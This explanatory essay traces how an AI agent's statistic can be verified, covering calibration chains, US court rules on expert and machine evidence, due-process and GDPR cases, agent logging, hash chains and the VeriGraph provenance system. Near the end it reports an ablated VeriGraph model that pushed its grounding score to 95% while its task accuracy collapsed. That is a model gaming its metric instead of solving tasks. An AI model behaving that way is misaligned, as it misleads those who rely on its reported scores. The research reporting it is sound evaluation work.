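Metrologists, who study measurement, use a stricter standard for what supports a number. A measurement is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, such as the definition of the kilogram. Each calibration adds to the uncertainty. For example, a laboratory might weigh a sample on a balance calibrated with a set of weights. The supplier of the weights compared them with its own standards, and a national institute calibrated those. If the weights contribute an uncertainty of 3 milligrams and the balance contributes 4, and the two errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is √(3² + 4²) = 5 milligrams. If the certificate for the weights is missing, the laboratory cannot claim traceability, even if its balance is excellent.

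The 18.4% also has a chain, from the percentage to the two means, then to the rows of the register, and then to the application forms and decision letters. The agency can document each link, but no institute keeps a standard processing time for comparison, so the chain ends with a definition the agency chose and a date a clerk wrote down.

The errors also combine differently. The laboratory can add up its uncertainties because it has measured each of them and they are mostly small. An agent that reads the wrong column makes an error of unpredictable size, and somebody has to check the query to find it because it won't show up in any certificate further up the chain.

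How much a small error in the register matters can depend on when it occurred. Suppose clerks recorded applications a day late on average in 2025 but not in 2024. The true 2025 mean is then 60.2 days, and the increase is (60.2 − 50.0) / 50.0, or 20.4%. If they were a day late in both years, the increase is (60.2 − 51.0) / 51.0, or 18.0%, which is close to the published figure. A statistician would therefore want to know whether the agency changed how it recorded applications between the two years, perhaps before asking how accurate the dates are.

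## What courts accept as support for a figure

Courts deal with disputed numbers in two situations. Sometimes one side in a lawsuit offers a number as evidence, perhaps to prove how much money it lost. Other times a person challenges a decision that a public body or a company used a number to make, such as whether to keep employing a teacher. Judges apply different rules in each situation, and an account of how the number was derived can succeed in one and fail in the other.

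### A number from an expert witness

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers opinions from expert witnesses, including the accountants and economists who calculate most of the contested figures in civil cases. The party that offers an opinion, called the proponent, must show the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets four requirements.

Suppose an association of claimants sues the benefits agency over delays, and the association's economist wants to tell the jury that decisions took 18.4% longer in 2025.

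1. The expert's specialised knowledge must help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. If the dispute is about how long a typical applicant waited, a rise in the mean may not help much.
2. The testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data. A complete case register probably qualifies, while an extract from one regional office may not.
3. It must be the product of reliable principles and methods. Nobody will object to comparing two means. If the economist's method was to ask an AI agent, the association has to show that asking the agent is reliable.
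4. The opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. Here the economist would have to defend counting withdrawn applications in a lawsuit about slow decisions.

The rule has included the words "more likely than not" since 2023. Before then, many courts admitted doubtful opinions and left the jury to decide how much weight they deserved, according to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee that drafts these rules.

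Judges also use factors from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They look at whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the field accepts it.

General Electric v. Joiner (1997) concerned whether the experts' data supported their conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, blamed his lung cancer partly on PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in the transformers he repaired. His experts cited experiments in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with large doses, but the mice had a different kind of cancer from Joiner's. The experts also cited four studies of disease in groups of people. One reported extra deaths but did not conclude that PCBs had caused them, and another didn't mention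 PCBs.

The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the opinions. It held that a judge need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning only by the expert's own assertion. The studies existed and the experts were qualified, but the gap between the studies and the conclusion was too wide.

A sentence from an AI agent can have the same defect. Until somebody produces the query and the rows it used, only the agent's word connects the 18.4% to the register. Even then, a gap remains between the data and the conclusion if the economist presents the rise in the mean as the typical applicant's experience.

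### What a certificate or a summary proves

Before a judge considers whether a printout is right, the proponent has to authenticate it by showing that it is what they say it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to agree. For the output of a process or system, the proponent can meet this requirement under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person do this in a written certificate, so no witness has to come to court just to authenticate a computer record.

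An agency official could therefore certify that a printout came from the agency's agent on 15 January 2026 and that the system was working normally, but the other side could still object that the number is wrong. Furman points out that the official note to Rule 902(13) expressly preserves that objection.

The phrase "accurate result" makes Rule 901(b)(9) sound more demanding than it is. The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for the rule's repeal because he thinks it is misplaced among the authentication rules. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, the drafting committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, accepted in a memorandum that the text confuses authentication with reliability. But he advised against repeal because repeal might make it harder to authenticate the output of simple machines.

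Rule 1006 fits a figure like 18.4% better. It lets a party use "a summary, chart, or calculation" to prove the content of records that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The party doesn't have to introduce all 22,000 case records, but the records must be admissible, and the other side must get a reasonable chance to examine or copy them. The other side's analyst can then recalculate both means, with or without withdrawals.

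A calculation under Rule 1006 proves what the records contain, but not that clerks entered the right dates. The rule also doesn't allow a party to present specialist judgement as a summary. If some 2025 cases were still open and the agent had estimated how long they would take, the association could argue that the resulting mean was an expert opinion and had to satisfy Rule 702.

### The expert who checked his figures with Copilot

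Matter of Weber, an October 2024 decision of the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, concerns a figure that a chatbot helped to check. A trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas for years before selling it. Her nephew, the beneficiary of the trust, argued that she should have sold it much earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, calculated what the delay had cost.

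Ranson testified that he had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on a language model, to cross-check his calculations. He couldn't recall what he had typed into it, say what sources it had relied on, or explain how it worked or arrived at an answer. Nobody testified about whether Copilot's calculations allowed for the fund's fees or for taxes.

The judge, Jonathan Schopf, then tried Copilot on the court's computers. He asked it what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on 31 January 2021.

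| Computer | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 |
| Second | $948,209.63 |
| Third | a little more than $951,000 |

The first answer already differed from Ranson's. The judge accepted that the variations weren't large, but he thought any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. He also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It answered that experts should verify them first, and he took this as a sign that its developers saw a need for human supervision.

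The three answers are within about 0.3% of each other. Parties to a damages claim often argue over much larger differences, so a court could reasonably have tolerated the variation alone. But three similar answers can all be wrong. Each implies annual growth of about 8.6%, which anyone could have compared with the fund's published returns. A spreadsheet of those returns, with separate columns for fees and taxes, would have supported the damages figure better than any number of further questions to Copilot.

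Copilot's statement about its own accuracy is weak evidence either way, because a chatbot can produce a modest or confident statement without any measurement of its accuracy.

Many New York courts, including this one, use the test from Frye v. United States (1923), which is older than Daubert and requires a method to be generally accepted in its field. Ranson insisted that using AI tools to draft expert reports was generally accepted in fiduciary services, but he couldn't name a publication to support this. Schopf held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing, in which the judge examines the method.

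The decision comes from a trial-level court, so other courts don't have to follow it. The judge also found that the trustee had not breached her duty by keeping the property, so the size of the loss did not decide the case. Still, the list of things Ranson couldn't say is useful to anyone explaining how a figure was derived. A saved copy of the conversation would have supplied the prompt and might have shown whether Copilot looked up the fund's returns or just produced a plausible total.

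A saved prompt can also damage the person who wrote it. *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (CBS News, September 2026) describes a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion in which the plaintiffs said an expert for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT for more than 80% of his report. One of his prompts was "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." The prompt specified the 0% figure before the model had analysed anything. A report containing only the conclusion would have hidden this from the jury.

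### The proposed rule on AI evidence

Ranson was an expert witness, so the court could test his use of Copilot under the ordinary rules for experts. Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply to a printout submitted with only a certificate or a witness who lacks expertise. Furman gives the example of facial recognition, where the witness may be someone who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works.

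In August 2025, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a first draft of Rule 707 for comment. That draft would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The rule is not in force. On 7 May 2026, after two hearings, the committee considered more than 70 written comments. It settled on a revised draft but decided to study it further before publishing it again (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

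The redraft applies when a party offers a product of artificial intelligence without an expert witness and Rule 702 would cover the same content from a human witness. The proponent would have to establish the four requirements, reworded slightly for a machine. That would ordinarily require an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence", though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The proponent would also have to give the other side enough notice to have a fair chance to respond.

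The rule covers evidence presented without an expert, but the draft requires an expert at an earlier stage. The expert would explain the system to the judge, who decides whether the jury may see the output. If the judge admits the output, the proponent could present it at trial without calling the expert again.

Whether the rule would cover the 18.4% depends on what the agent did. If it only ran a query that an official had written, the result is a calculation from records, and a party could use Rule 1006. If the agent chose the measure and decided how to treat withdrawals, the other side could argue that it had done an economist's work. The draft uses a 2020 statute's definition of artificial intelligence, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. That definition doesn't settle the question, because it is unclear whether choosing a mean over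 a median counts as a decision.

A draft committee note lists matters that judges would usually consider. For the agency's figure, they would work out roughly as follows.

- **Inputs.** The judge would consider whether the data going into the process were sufficient for a valid result, and whether the AI's training data represented the population in the case. The first point concerns the register. The second is hard to answer for a commercial language model whose supplier keeps the training data secret.
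- **Validation.** Somebody should have tested the process in circumstances similar enough to the case. A test of the agent on questions about case durations would count for more than a high score on school mathematics.
- **Records.** The judge would look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". An agency that had set its agent to delete conversations after 30 days would start badly.
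- **Independent evaluation.** It matters whether anyone other than the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators can get access, for example through research licences that are available in practice.
- **Disclosure.** The opponent should have enough information about how and why the process works, comparable with what a human expert would have to disclose.

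The item on records comes closest to what auditors and statisticians want, but the proponent would still have to show that the other requirements are met. For example, someone could save every prompt and query behind the 18.4% but have chosen the wrong measure for the lawsuit.

### Validation in place of an explanation

The draft note also says that when nobody can explain a system's result, the judge should in most cases find that the proponent has not shown the method to be reliable. The committee compares this with an expert who relies on experience. A building inspector, for example, can't simply cite 30 years in the job, but has to explain how that experience led to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis for it.

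Under the note, the proponent could get around this problem by calling an expert to explain how the developers trained the machine, and by presenting validation studies showing that the process "leads to a low rate of error".

The rule requires the proponent to prove reliability, and an explanation is one way to do that. If a system has done well in a large validation study on similar cases, a judge has some reason to trust its next answer, even if no one can describe the steps inside it. An expert might also give a clear explanation of a method that often fails.

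The substitution works only if the studies resemble the case. A validation study in which the agent calculated mean durations correctly 98 times out of 100 would support the arithmetic behind the 18.4%. It would not show whether the mean was the right measure unless the study also had agreed answers to that kind of question. Courts have faced similar problems in disputes over DNA-matching software, where defendants have asked to see how the programs work and prosecutors have pointed to validation studies.

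Even after a judge admits AI output, the opponent is at a disadvantage because a lawyer can't cross-examine a printout the way they could an economist. The draft note suggests that the opponent could introduce contrary reports or expert testimony, or show that the system had given inconsistent answers. If the agency's agent had answered 7.3% the first time and 18.4% the second, the opponent could tell the jury about both answers. The note also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

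### Whether the rule is needed

Supporters of Rule 707 argue that a party shouldn't be able to avoid the tests for expert evidence by not calling an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the proposal because AI output often functions like expert testimony. According to Furman, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

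The Justice Department opposed the proposal because it believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the proposal dealt with speculative future needs, according to the law firm Proskauer. Weber and the 3M lawsuit, the two best-known examples of experts misusing chatbots, show that AI figures can be poor evidence, but they don't settle the disagreement. In both, the AI output reached the court through an expert whom the other side could question, and existing rules were enough to expose the problem. The argument for a new rule depends on cases with no expert to question.

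Other critics shared the committee's aim but objected to the rule's wording. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that sets out how to offer AI output without an expert might lead more parties to try it. The redraft partly addresses this concern by normally requiring an expert, and the committee states in the draft note that it doesn't want to encourage parties to replace live experts with AI.

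The term "machine-generated" was also a problem because it seemed to cover thermometers and truck logs. The first version exempted simple scientific instruments. Capra, the committee's reporter, thought that this exemption, the draft note and judges' good sense would confine the rule to machine data that approximates human thinking. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, was less confident. It pointed out that a mercury thermometer, one of the note's examples of a simple instrument, doesn't generate anything by machine and has little in common with a Google Maps result (AAJ, 2026). The redraft replaced the term with "artificial intelligence".

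In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a witness at a January hearing objected that judges shouldn't have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit models and algorithms, and argued that the committee should write separate standards for machines. But separate standards would treat the same output differently depending on whether an expert presented it, which is a problem for the committee. The redraft keeps the four requirements and leaves most of the machine-specific questions to the note.

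Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, would close the gap differently, by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The hearsay rule generally prevents witnesses from repeating what another person said out of court to prove that it was true. The abstract of his article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT had concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator. Bellin argues that no current rule squarely prevents this testimony. Under his proposal, it would be hearsay, and a court could admit it only under one of the exceptions to the rule.

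Hearsay law already has many exceptions, such as those for business records and for statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. Bellin thinks this framework is well suited to separating good AI evidence from bad. An official at the agency who wanted to repeat the agent's 18.4% in court would have to find an exception that covered it. A dated log and a saved query could help show that the figure was trustworthy.

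The committee considered the hearsay rule a poor fit. In Furman's account, the cure for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin could reply that many hearsay exceptions already admit statements from people who never testify, because something else makes the statements trustworthy. But judges would then have to decide what makes a model's statement trustworthy, and they would probably look at its data, tests and records, much as under Rule 707. Bellin's proposal has the advantage of starting from a simple rule that the officer may not repeat ChatGPT's answer unless the prosecution finds an exception.

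The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes were necessary. Lawyers for Civil Justice proposed questions for it in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, including how to write rules that would stay workable as the technology changes. The project has since come no closer to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, amid concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. Bellin's abstract treats the federal proposal as having failed at the public comment stage. That is true of the version published in 2025, but the committee kept the redraft for further study.

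Rule 707 could not have taken effect immediately, whatever was decided in October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that any version was more than three years away at the earliest. Until one takes effect, a party who wants to keep an unexplained AI figure out of a federal trial has to rely on Rule 702 and the other existing rules. The draft note has no legal force, but a lawyer can still use its list to decide what to request from the other side.

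### When a number decides a person's case

A teacher who loses a job because of a score wants to know whether the score is right and how to contest it. In the United States, constitutional due process limits how the government can take away a protected interest, such as a secure job or a benefit someone is entitled to. The government must generally give the person notice of its reasons and a meaningful chance to respond.

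Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017) was a dispute over teacher scores produced by a statistical system called EVAAS. The system estimated each teacher's effect on students by comparing the students' test results with their expected progress. The school district aimed to stop employing 85% of the teachers whose scores were rated ineffective. The software company SAS, which ran the system, treated the equations and source code as trade secrets, and the district did not check the scores itself.

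The teachers' expert testified that nobody could effectively challenge a score without SAS's equations, code, decision rules and assumptions. The district did not rebut this testimony. Judge Stephen Smith noted that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code.

The district had also told teachers that correcting a mistake in one score would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change everyone else's score. The judge found the possible effect on other scores even more troubling than the district's concern about cost.

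The judge refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the district had denied them fair procedure, but rejected their other constitutional claims. He didn't order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public body makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. The parties later settled, so no court finally decided whether the scores had violated the teachers' rights. The district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

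The teachers had no way to reperform the calculation, a complaint auditors would recognise. An auditor can ask for a file under professional rules, but the teachers had to go to court to establish that they were entitled to one. Publishing the average accuracy of the scores would not have solved their problem, because a system can be accurate for most teachers and still have the wrong students listed under one teacher's name.

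K.W. v. Armstrong concerned the individual budgets that Idaho gave adults with developmental disabilities for services under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The state calculated each budget with a statistical formula, using answers about the person's needs. When budgets fell, participants received notices that did not explain the reduction well enough for them to contest it. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting the participants.

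The following year, Judge Lynn Winmill found the formula unreliable enough to deprive participants of their benefits arbitrarily. Its developers had discarded a large part of the historical records they meant to use because the data were incomplete or implausible, and the state had not adequately tested how well the formula worked. The state had to repair it and improve its explanations and appeals procedure.

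The Houston teachers couldn't check the calculation, but the Idaho participants obtained the formula, and their experts could then show what was wrong with it. Disclosing the formula didn't excuse the state from having a sound method. A benefits agency that published its AI agent's query and full log would therefore still be open to legal challenge if the query used bad data.

### An explanation under European law

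The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. They are entitled to this explanation without having to show that the decision was wrong.

In C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025 what that information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found CK insufficiently creditworthy. CK wanted to know how the assessment was made, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving more details, partly to protect its trade secrets.

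The Court held that the company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using CK's personal data to obtain the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough by itself, because an ordinary person could not understand either.

The Court suggested that an explanation might work if it told the person how much the result would have changed with different personal data. An invented example is: "Your score was 55 and the operator required 60. With no missed payments in the past two years, it would have been 63." CK could check the missed payments against bank records and dispute them if they never happened.

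The word "actually" rules out a general brochure about credit scoring, and it also creates a difficulty for agents built on language models. Suppose the benefits agency let such an agent decide how much each claimant should receive. If the model only extracted income and rent from the forms and ordinary software applied a published formula, the agency could tell each claimant which values it used and how the formula treated them. If the model chose the amount itself, the agency could ask it for reasons, but would need other evidence that those reasons actually determined the amount.

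Trade secrets don't automatically override the right. If a company believes the information contains protected secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law could not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. In Houston, by contrast, the judge left the secrets protected and criticized the policy of relying on them.

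The GDPR would not help the committee member with the 18.4%. That figure describes 22,000 cases and decides none of them.

### Who has to prove what

| Setting | What is necessary | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Expert evidence in a US federal court | All four requirements of Rule 702, more likely than not | The party offering the figure |
| Authentication of a computer record | Enough evidence to find that the record is what the party claims | The party offering the record |
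| A US public body's decision about a person | Reasons and a meaningful chance to find and contest an error | The body must provide them, but a person who sues must prove that the procedure was inadequate |
| An automated decision under the GDPR | An intelligible explanation of what was actually done with the person's data | The organisation responsible for the data |

Who bears the burden matters when records are missing. If the association's economist cannot recover the prompt behind a figure, the association may fail to meet Rule 702 and lose the evidence. In a due process case, the claimant has to show that the procedure is unfair, but the public body holds the records. The Houston teachers overcame this by arguing that the lack of information was itself the violation. Under the GDPR, a company that has kept no record of how it reached a score may be unable to give the explanation it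 owes.

The same account is also more useful in some settings than in others. A validation study showing a low error rate could help get a figure admitted under Rule 702, and under draft Rule 707 it might make up for a process that nobody can explain. But it would not show CK which personal data led to the refusal. The short statement about missed payments might satisfy CK, but a judge applying Rule 702 would still need evidence that the scoring method was reliable.

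## Keeping a log of the agent's steps and linking it to the number

In Matter of Weber, Charles Ranson could not reconstruct his exchange with Copilot for the court. The benefits agency can avoid this problem if its agent's software records each step as it happens. The committee member then has more to check than a sentence about 18.4%. The agency still has to link the number to the right step and give the member some reason to believe the log.

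### What the log contains

A log of the run might hold six events, all from 15 January 2026.

| | Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Prompt | How have processing times changed since 2024? |
| 2 | 10:02:19 | Database query | `SELECT closing_year, days FROM case_register WHERE closing_year IN (2024, 2025)` |
| 3 | 10:02:21 | Rows returned | 22,000 rows, of which 10,000 are for 2024 and 12,000 for 2025 |
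| 4 | 10:02:34 | Code run | Take the mean of `days` for each year, then `(m2025 - m2024) / m2024` |
| 5 | 10:02:35 | Output | 50.0, 59.2, 0.184 |
| 6 | 10:02:41 | Final sentence | Decisions took 18.4% longer in 2025 than in 2024. |

Event 2 shows the committee member that the figure came from the case register, not an old press release, and event 4 gives the formula. The query has no condition that removes withdrawn cases, so both means include them. A reader will notice this only if they know that the register marks withdrawals, because the log has no entry for a choice the agent never considered.

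Each event needs more detail than fits in a table. The log should give the time because clerks keep correcting the register, so the same query may return different rows a week later. The name `case_register` therefore doesn't identify the data, and the log should also give the date of the copy that the agent read, the number of rows and a fingerprint, which is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. If anyone edits the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. The agency can securely store one dated copy of the 22,000 confidential records and put only the fingerprint in the log it shows to outsiders.

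As in an audit file, the log should give the exact version of the model and its settings, and not just the product's name.

The exact input is everything the model received, including the agency's standing instructions, earlier messages in the conversation and whatever the software passed on from each tool, which may be less than the tool returned. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent whose software cuts each part of a tool's result to 1,200 characters and keeps only the five latest results in full. Suppose the benefits agency's software did something similar, and the model guessed the means from the first few dozen rows instead of running code. A log that contained only the database's full reply would suggest that the model had seen all 22,000 cases.

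The exact output includes error messages and failed attempts as well as the result the agent used.

### PROV and OpenTelemetry

The agency can record all this using an existing data model, PROV-DM, instead of inventing its own format. PROV-DM comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web standards body. It describes how something came about in terms of entities (such as files and numbers), activities (things that happen) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). The term "agent" in PROV therefore covers the official who asked the question as well as the AI.

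OpenTelemetry is a set of open standards and tools for recording what software does as it runs. It represents each run as a trace, which is made up of spans. Each span records one operation's start and end times, the operation that contains it, and any other details engineers choose to attach.

| In the agency's run | In PROV | In OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | A set of linked records | One trace |
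| The query and the code run | Two activities | Two spans |
| The register extract | An entity that the code run used | A detail attached to a span, such as the fingerprint |
| The result, 0.184 | An entity that the code run generated, derived from the extract | A detail attached to the code's span |
| The official and the model | Two agents | Details attached to the trace's spans |

Engineers can use spans to find a step that failed or took too long. PROV is better suited to tracing 0.184 back to the extract, because derivation is one of its basic relations. An agency could collect spans during the run and convert them into PROV records afterwards.

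Both formats come from older work on data and distributed software. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, finds that these formats don't fully capture features specific to language-model agents, such as generated claims and the reasons given for tool calls. PROV also has no relation that means "supports" or "contradicts". With PROV alone, the agency can record that 18.4% derives from the register, but not that the register supports the sentence.

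### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require systems that the Act classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). This duty has not started yet. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use.

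The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and set the current start dates. The duty begins on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as evaluating whether people are eligible for public benefits. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, it begins on 2 August 2028. Systems already in service before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

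An agent that calculates an average for an oversight committee probably falls outside Annex III, but it would probably be covered if the agency also used it to decide claims.

Even then, the agency would find little in Article 12 about what to record. Its only list of minimum fields applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, what to record depends on the intended purpose and the risk assessment, according to aai-institute's *record keeping*, a guide to complying with the Act. Technical standards are supposed to fill in these details. By October 2026, the EU had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the others were still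 in development, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that the usual log fields (inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors) are not enough to comply with the Article where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It says many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. The six events above, for example, do not show whether an official read the sentence before it went out, which was one of the things the committee member might have been asking.

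### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

Article 12 doesn't mention protecting a log from later edits. The committee member might reasonably worry about such edits, since the agency keeps the log and has an interest in what it contains.

A hash chain makes edits to the log detectable. The software uses a hash function to calculate each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so the last fingerprint depends on every entry.

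You can work a toy version by hand. It treats the three numbers in event 5 as separate entries and drops their decimal points, which gives 500, 592 and 184. Each fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of the new entry and three times the previous fingerprint.

- The first entry has nothing before it, so its fingerprint is 500.
- For the next, 3 × 500 + 592 = 2,092, which leaves 092.
- Then 3 × 92 + 184 = 460.

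If an official later changes the 2025 mean from 59.2 to 58.2, the middle fingerprint becomes 082 and the last becomes 3 × 82 + 184 = 430. Anyone who knows that the chain ended in 460 can tell that somebody has altered it.

With this toy rule, a forger could easily find other numbers that end in 460. A real hash function, such as SHA-256, produces a 64-character fingerprint and is designed to make it impractical to find a second text with the same one. But the agency holds the whole log, so it could still change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. To prevent this, the agency has to give the last fingerprint to somebody it doesn't control, such as its external auditor, on the day of the run.

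If the auditor's copy matches, nobody has changed, removed or inserted an entry since that day. But a match isn't evidence that the entries were true when the software wrote them. If the extract was missing a regional office on 15 January, the chain will preserve the entry "22,000 rows" without showing the omission. It also can't reveal events the software never recorded.

Few developers seem to offer tamper-evident logs. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of them, and the published descriptions of the agent-monitoring and provenance systems they compared mention neither tamper evidence nor digital signatures. Some of those systems may have unreported protections. Without such protections, a reader has to trust whoever holds the log. This is a particular problem in an audit, because the person reading the log usually isn't the one who produced it.

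### What influenced the answer and what supports it

A log can be genuine and complete without showing the reader which events matter. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an answer from what supports it. A tool's output can change an agent's decision without justifying it, and a false item in the agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion.

The official's prompt influenced the answer in the agency's run, since a request for "the typical wait" might have led the agent to the median. But the evidence that anything took 18.4% longer is the 22,000 durations, not the prompt. If the agent had also opened a press release that mentioned "growing delays", the release might have affected the agent's wording, and the log would list it alongside the query as though the two were equally important.

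The survey also grades links by where they come from, which helps in deciding how far to rely on them.

- The software can record some links directly, such as the fact that the code read the extract and returned 0.184.
- Other links are somebody's inference. A person or another model has to judge whether a rise in the mean supports the words "took longer". Showing that the prompt caused the choice of the mean is also an inference, and requires something like running the agent again with a different prompt.
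- The agent declares some links itself, for example by stating that it used the mean because that is standard practice. Wang and colleagues consider these the weakest.

A diagram that draws all three as identical arrows hides the difference.

### Building the links during the run: VeriGraph

In VeriGraph, the agent builds an evidence graph as it works. Jin and colleagues at Renmin University of China trained a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, to include special commands in the Python code it writes. The graph has data nodes, which are raw files and the values that code computes from them, and claim nodes, which are sentences. Three kinds of link connect the nodes.

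A computational link connects the values a piece of code read to the values it created. The software identifies these values for each piece of code and keeps the raw files and the code in order, so a reviewer can recalculate any value.

A grounding link goes from data to a claim. The agent writes a sentence with a blank and names the value that belongs there, and the software fills it in, so the agent can't miscopy that value. The agent's instructions forbid typed-in numbers, and the software rejects a sentence with no blank, but a sentence with one blank and a second, typed-in number would apparently pass.

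A derivational link goes from one or more claims to a new claim, and the agent has to write down its reasoning.

For the 18.4%, the graph could look like this:

1. Computational links run from the register extract to the two lists of durations, from those to the means of 50.0 and 59.2, and from the means to 0.184.
2. A grounding link joins 0.184 to the claim "The mean duration of all cases rose by 18.4%."
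3. A derivational link joins that claim to "Decisions took 18.4% longer in 2025 than in 2024", with the reason that the mean measures how long decisions take.

An answer is traceable if the links from every claim in it lead back to raw data. The committee member could follow the links by hand and would find the weakest point at step 3, where somebody can object that withdrawn cases aren't decisions.

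A claim can pass the test even if its source doesn't support it. If the agent added "because experienced staff left" and named the 18.4% claim as its premise, that sentence would also trace back to the register, which contains nothing about staff. Jin and colleagues therefore treat support separately from traceability, and during training they had another model check whether each conclusion followed from its premises.

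They also acknowledge that a grounding link "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". The software can check that a value exists, but not that the sentence around it describes the value correctly. If the agent had written "The typical applicant waited 18.4% longer", the link would lead to the right value but the sentence would be wrong.

One of their own examples seems to contain such a mistake. The agent wrote a report on 138,236 card payments, and one of its listed claims is that fee rates run from 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. Merchants don't pay half of every sale in card fees, so the rates are probably in some smaller unit. The claim is properly linked to the table of fees. A reviewer who followed the link and looked up the unit could find the problem in a minute or two instead of searching through 29 rounds of code, but the link doesn't help unless someone follows it.

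#### The grounding rate

Jin and colleagues measured how often an agent's record backs up its answer, which they call the grounding rate. VeriGraph scored 87.61% across four sets of data-analysis tasks. The best ordinary agent they compared it with, which used GPT-5.4, scored 78.52%. (The paper's text mentions a lead of 14.04 points, but that is over an agent using Claude 4.5 Opus.)

A language model first split each final answer into single factual claims. For each claim, a program then picked out the parts of the agent's record that shared the most numbers and words with it. Another language model judged whether those parts were enough to support the claim. The grounding rate is the share of claims that the second model accepted.

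The comparison favours VeriGraph in one respect. The judge checked ordinary agents' answers against the full record of their reasoning, code and results, but checked VeriGraph's answers against the claim nodes behind them. Because VeriGraph's answers consist of claims from that same graph, the judge was often comparing a sentence with itself or a similar one, while it had to find support for the other agents' sentences in code and output. That may account for part of VeriGraph's 9-point lead. The claim nodes also don't include the raw data, so a judge that saw only them could not have caught the mistake about card fees.

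A high grounding rate also doesn't mean the answers are good. Without one stage of training, the rate rose to 95.01%, but the model's score on one set of questions about tables fell from 73.58 to 6.22. It had learned to make well-linked statements without learning to solve the tasks. The full version's overall task score was 73.68, about the same as the best ordinary agent's 73.22, so the links didn't reduce accuracy.

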